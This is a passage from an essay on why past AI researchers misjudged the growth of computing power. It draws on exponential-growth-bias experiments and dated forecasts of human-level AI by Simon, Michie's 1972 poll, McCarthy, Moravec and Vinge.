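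Better methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and a 1989 workstation could have used them with a somewhat longer wait. This supports McCarthy's belief that people were using their computers badly. But finding such methods takes many experiments. At three days each, one workstation could run about 120 a year, while Karpathy's laptop could run several hundred in a day. Even a much better digit reader would also have been unable to recognize other objects, such as dogs.

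Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the training compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, converts this estimate into a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Training compute rose about 40-million-fold over the same years, from AlexNet to GPT-4. On these figures, better algorithms and more computing power both mattered a great deal, and computing power mattered more, although the comparison is rough because AlexNet and GPT-4 do such different things.

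Gundlach's team then looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other known improvements added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing. TeamDay's *A 15-Year Whirlwind Tour of How Modern AI Models Came to Be*, a summary of one of Dean's talks, puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 100 times.

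If the advantage of a good design depends on scale, credit for progress can't be divided neatly between computing and methods, and small experiments could have hidden good ideas as well as the value of larger networks. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1990 would probably have tested it on a few thousand words, found little or no improvement over simpler designs, and moved on.

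## Whether researchers misjudged exponential growth

AI researchers could miss the effect of more computing because their experiments were small, but they may also have underestimated exponential growth itself. Most people badly underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. A researcher with this bias could have known that computers doubled in speed every two years and still expected far too little from the next forty years. But the bias would tend to make forecasts of human-level AI too late, and several well-known ones were too early.

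### The pollution experiment

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published an experiment in which they showed people an air pollution index that rose over five consecutive years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants had to predict the index five years later, and others had to predict when it would reach 25,000. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the index should reach roughly 25,000 five years after the last figure shown. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that in some versions of the task 90% of the participants gave an answer below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it. People did no better when they saw a graph, or when they predicted each of the five years in turn.

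Wagenaar and Sagaria concluded that people do multiply, but by much too small a factor. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, their model of a person's estimate is

estimated growth over n years = (α × e^(βb))^n

where α measures a general willingness to name large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate that the person takes into account. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. In the pollution task b is 1, so someone with β = 0.20 and α = 1 would predict

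148 × e^(0.20 × 5) ≈ 400

instead of 25,000.

A computer that doubles in speed every two years doubles twenty times in forty years and becomes about a million times faster. Someone with the same β would expect only four doublings, or a 16-fold improvement. Nobody tested the model on computers or over forty years, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

In 2022 Hanjo Hamann pointed out two flaws in the experiment. First, the numbers don't follow an exact exponential curve, because the ratio between neighboring numbers varies from 2.3 to 2.9. This can't explain the result, since even the lowest ratio would give an answer of about 10,000. His second, more serious objection is that pollution doesn't have to keep growing exponentially, so a participant who expected it to level off may have been making a reasonable forecast. An AI researcher of 1975 who expected progress in computing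 to slow down would have been in the same position, and on Nordhaus's figures would have been right for the next ten years.

Later experiments avoided this problem by asking about savings and loans, where compound interest determines the right answer. Teichman and Zamir show that these experiments also found the bias.

### Expertise, training and better charts

Participants in the early studies relied on intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. AI researchers could do the arithmetic, so it might seem that they would not misjudge exponential growth.

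The evidence on this is mixed. In one study that Teichman and Zamir describe, people with a calculator or pencil and paper did no better than people who weren't allowed to use them. A calculator only helps someone who sets up the right calculation, and in another study about a third of the participants multiplied the growth per period by the number of periods. At 41% a year, which means doubling every two years, that method gives an 18-fold increase over forty years. People also seem to have little idea why they go wrong. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was barely related to how much it helped them.

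Education reduces the bias but does not remove it. Advanced students of economics and business still underestimated growth, though less than other students did. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found smaller errors among those who knew more mathematics. But Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found no significant difference between computer science students and language students in Vilnius until both groups had a short lesson, after which the computer science students improved more.

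Experience may also help. Israelis who had lived through very high inflation estimated its effects better than Canadians did, possibly because they had constant feedback from prices. AI researchers had comparable experience with the price of computers, which is some reason to expect them to do better than an ordinary student.

Researchers also had access to better charts than most participants. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so exponential growth appears as a straight line that can be extended with a ruler. Moore used this scale for his 1965 graph. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared logarithmic and ordinary charts using invented coronavirus case figures for three countries. When participants were asked which of two countries the third would come to resemble, 96% chose correctly from a logarithmic chart and 60% from an ordinary one.

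Logarithmic charts made it harder to see how large the numbers were. When participants were asked for the number of cases on a particular day, 86% read it correctly from the ordinary chart and 42% from the logarithmic one. The vertical axis of Moore's graph is in doublings, so the forecast of 65,000 components appears at 16. It is easy to extend the trend correctly on such a graph without noticing how large the change is.

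Moore's law should also have been easier to judge than air pollution because people usually state it as a doubling time. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment that presented the same epidemic as either growing by 26% a day or doubling every three days. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that giving people doubling times significantly reduces the bias.

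Researchers could also think about falling prices instead of rising speeds, as Moravec did with transistors. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that fell exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. About a quarter of them extrapolated correctly. The typical student took account of more than half of the growth rate, compared with a fifth of it for rising series. This is probably because the answer has to lie between the last number and zero, which leaves much less room for error.

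Following the field closely may have been a disadvantage. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, because fewer points make each jump look bigger. Similarly, a researcher who read about every new computer would have seen many small improvements instead of the single huge one between the machines of 1955 and 1975. However, the students who saw fewer points were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to name a large number.

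None of the experiments that Teichman and Zamir review tested technical experts forecasting their own field. The participants with relevant training were students, and the questions were usually about money or disease. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study of professional ecologists, but it tested how accurately they read graphs rather than how well they forecast. So the experiments make it plausible that AI researchers underestimated the growth of computing, but they can't show that this happened.

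### Dated forecasts of human-level AI

The best-known forecast of human-level AI was too early. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Researchers who underestimated hardware growth and based their forecasts on it should have put human-level AI too far in the future, but Simon reasoned from what problem-solving programs had already achieved, not from a rate of hardware growth.

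A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of what the field as a whole expected. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, including estimates of how many years it would take a computer system to show adult human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

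These computer scientists were much more cautious than Simon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that more than four decades later, almost three-quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. An answer of 50 years meant 2022, which now looks like a far better prediction than 1985 or 1992.

The poll recorded dates but not reasons, so some respondents may have had hardware in mind. Michie himself apparently did not. He wrote that an objective basis for predicting the progress of machine intelligence would be desirable but did not exist. He didn't mention the growth of computing power in his discussion of forecasting, although Kenneth Knight's measurements had been in print for years.

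McCarthy gave the widest range for human-level intelligence, "between 5 and 500 years", in *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), his written answers for an interview. He explained that AI had conceptual problems that nobody had formulated, and compared it with genetics, where a century passed between Mendel and the genetic code. Hardware played no part in this explanation. He was more definite about things that needed fewer new ideas. He expected industrial robots with vision to become economically important within five to ten years, and doubted that household robots would arrive within fifty.

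In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

| Forecast | Dates implied | Based on hardware growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | By 1985 | No |
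| Michie's poll, 1972 | About 1992, about 2022, or later | Reasons not recorded |
| Moravec, 1976 | About 1986, for the hardware | Yes |
| McCarthy, 1987 | 1992 to 2487 | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Yes |

Famous forecasts may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

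Expert predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

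The preference for predicting a wait of about twenty years suggests that many forecasters were not extrapolating hardware growth. If a calculation made in 1970 shows that computers will be powerful enough in 2010, repeating it in 1990 should still give about 2010, so the predicted wait should shrink from forty years to twenty. A forecast that stays twenty years ahead whenever people make it must have some other basis, or come from a calculation whose inputs keep changing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 95 predictions come from many people, who could have started from different estimates of the computing power required.

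Some forecasters in the database reasoned from hardware, a type of argument Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster picks a level of computing power, often an estimate of the brain's, and predicts AI when computers reach it. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if AI requires no new insights, and that forecasters often don't show this. Engineers can predict the progress of steady work fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new insight.

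The objection applies to Moravec only in part, because he gave a reason why faster computers would help people find the ideas. His estimates also had an advantage over Simon's because he wrote down each step. Armstrong's later paper *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* lists the superiority of models over expert judgment among its lessons. A model can still give the wrong date, as Moravec's did in 1976, but other people can then find out which number was wrong.

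### Three different errors

Forecasters can misjudge exponential growth by getting the growth factor wrong, by getting the date wrong, or by getting the factor right but not foreseeing what the growth would make possible. Experiments on exponential growth bias test mainly for the first error and, to some extent, the second.

People who published growth factors in the 1960s and 1970s most often erred by setting them too high. Knight's 81% a year was probably too fast, Rein Turn's projected prices for 1985 were too low, and Moravec expected a thousandfold fall in prices over a decade in which they fell about ninefold. Exponential growth bias would have made their estimates of growth too low. But these people had done the arithmetic, so their errors are weak evidence of how colleagues who hadn't done it judged growth.

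Those colleagues may well have underestimated the growth, as Knight believed most people in computing did. Even people living through exponential growth can misjudge it. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports that respondents underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because they had in effect treated the growth as linear. Licklider's maxim about overestimating one year and underestimating ten describes the same pattern.

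Simon's forecast doesn't fit that pattern, because he overestimated what twenty years would bring. Exponential growth bias alone also can't explain a date that is too early. In another of Wagenaar and Timmers's experiments, which Teichman and Zamir describe, people watched simulated duckweed spread across a pond and predicted when it would cover the surface. They underestimated the growth and so overestimated the time it would take. The same bias would make people predict too late a date for computers becoming fast enough. If computers double in speed every two years, a million-fold improvement takes forty years, but someone who takes account of only a fifth of the growth rate will expect it to take two hundred.

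A forecaster with this bias could still predict too early a date by also underestimating how many doublings were needed. By Nordhaus's figures, price-performance rose about 340-fold in the twenty years after Simon's prediction. Simon could have foreseen that increase exactly and made the same prediction if he thought the computers of 1965 were nearly good enough. Anyone who believed, as McCarthy did, that existing computers could support human-level intelligence didn't need the growth rate to make a forecast.

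Errors about the amount of computing needed have a limited effect on a forecast date. If the brain requires ten times as much as a forecaster thinks, computers need 3.3 more doublings, or less than seven years at two years per doubling. Errors about missing ideas can shift the date by any amount, which is why McCarthy's range was so wide. Simon almost certainly misjudged how hard the programs would be to write, and calculating hardware growth more accurately wouldn't have corrected that.

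Failing to picture what faster computers would make possible is different from misjudging exponential growth. The experiments test only whether people can estimate a number. An AI researcher could correctly calculate that computers would be a million times faster in forty years and still have no idea which programs would then work. Hinton described a failure of imagination of this kind when he admitted that his group hadn't realized data and computing power were the main problem, since that mistake wasn't about how fast either was growing.

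It is harder to say whether McCarthy made this error. In 1976 he saw no guarantee that even a billion-fold increase in processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted, would be enough with the ideas AI then had. He understood how large that increase was. His judgment was about the methods of 1976, and it may have been correct for them. He didn't foresee how much the extra computing would help people find and test better methods, although he allowed that Moravec's million-fold increase might be part of the shortest path.

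Exponential growth bias could still explain why so many researchers left no estimate. Somebody who vaguely expected computers to become 16 times faster over a career had little reason to think hard about the consequences. This explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed, because nobody can show that researchers who never wrote down a number had the wrong one in mind.

### Hindsight and the people who proved right

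Much of the evidence about what researchers expected comes from interviews and essays decades later, and people remember their own predictions badly. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened, an error known as hindsight bias.

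In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski suspects that exponential growth makes the problem worse, because people who don't like to imagine its effects may also not like to remember that they failed to imagine them. He recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens.

Moravec is one of the few people in this history whose memories can be checked in this way. In 2004 he wrote that McCarthy had thought AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec left out McCarthy's concession about the million-fold increase, so the disagreement looked simpler than it had been. He also remembered his own proposal as much more expensive than the one in his essay, which made the old forecast look more reasonable, as hindsight bias would predict. Alan Kay showed a milder effect when he used the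 name "Moore's law" for a calculation he made in 1968, since he probably learned the name later.

Hinton's and Dean's admissions that they were wrong are easier to trust than their explanations of why. After neural networks succeeded with a great deal of computing power, people would naturally remember a lack of it as the obstacle, even if several other explanations had seemed just as good at the time.

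Interviewers also choose whom to ask. Hinton has told his story many times because neural networks succeeded, and people still read Moravec's essay because computers improved roughly as he said they would over the long run. Other researchers presumably made equally confident predictions, based on hardware or neural networks, that turned out to be wrong, and few people look for them. If hand-written knowledge had produced human-level AI in the 1990s, historians would probably quote Minsky and McCarthy on why computing power was a distraction.

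Michie's poll of computer scientists avoids this problem better than any other source from the period, because they answered in 1972, before anyone could select them for having been right. But the poll included no question about hardware.
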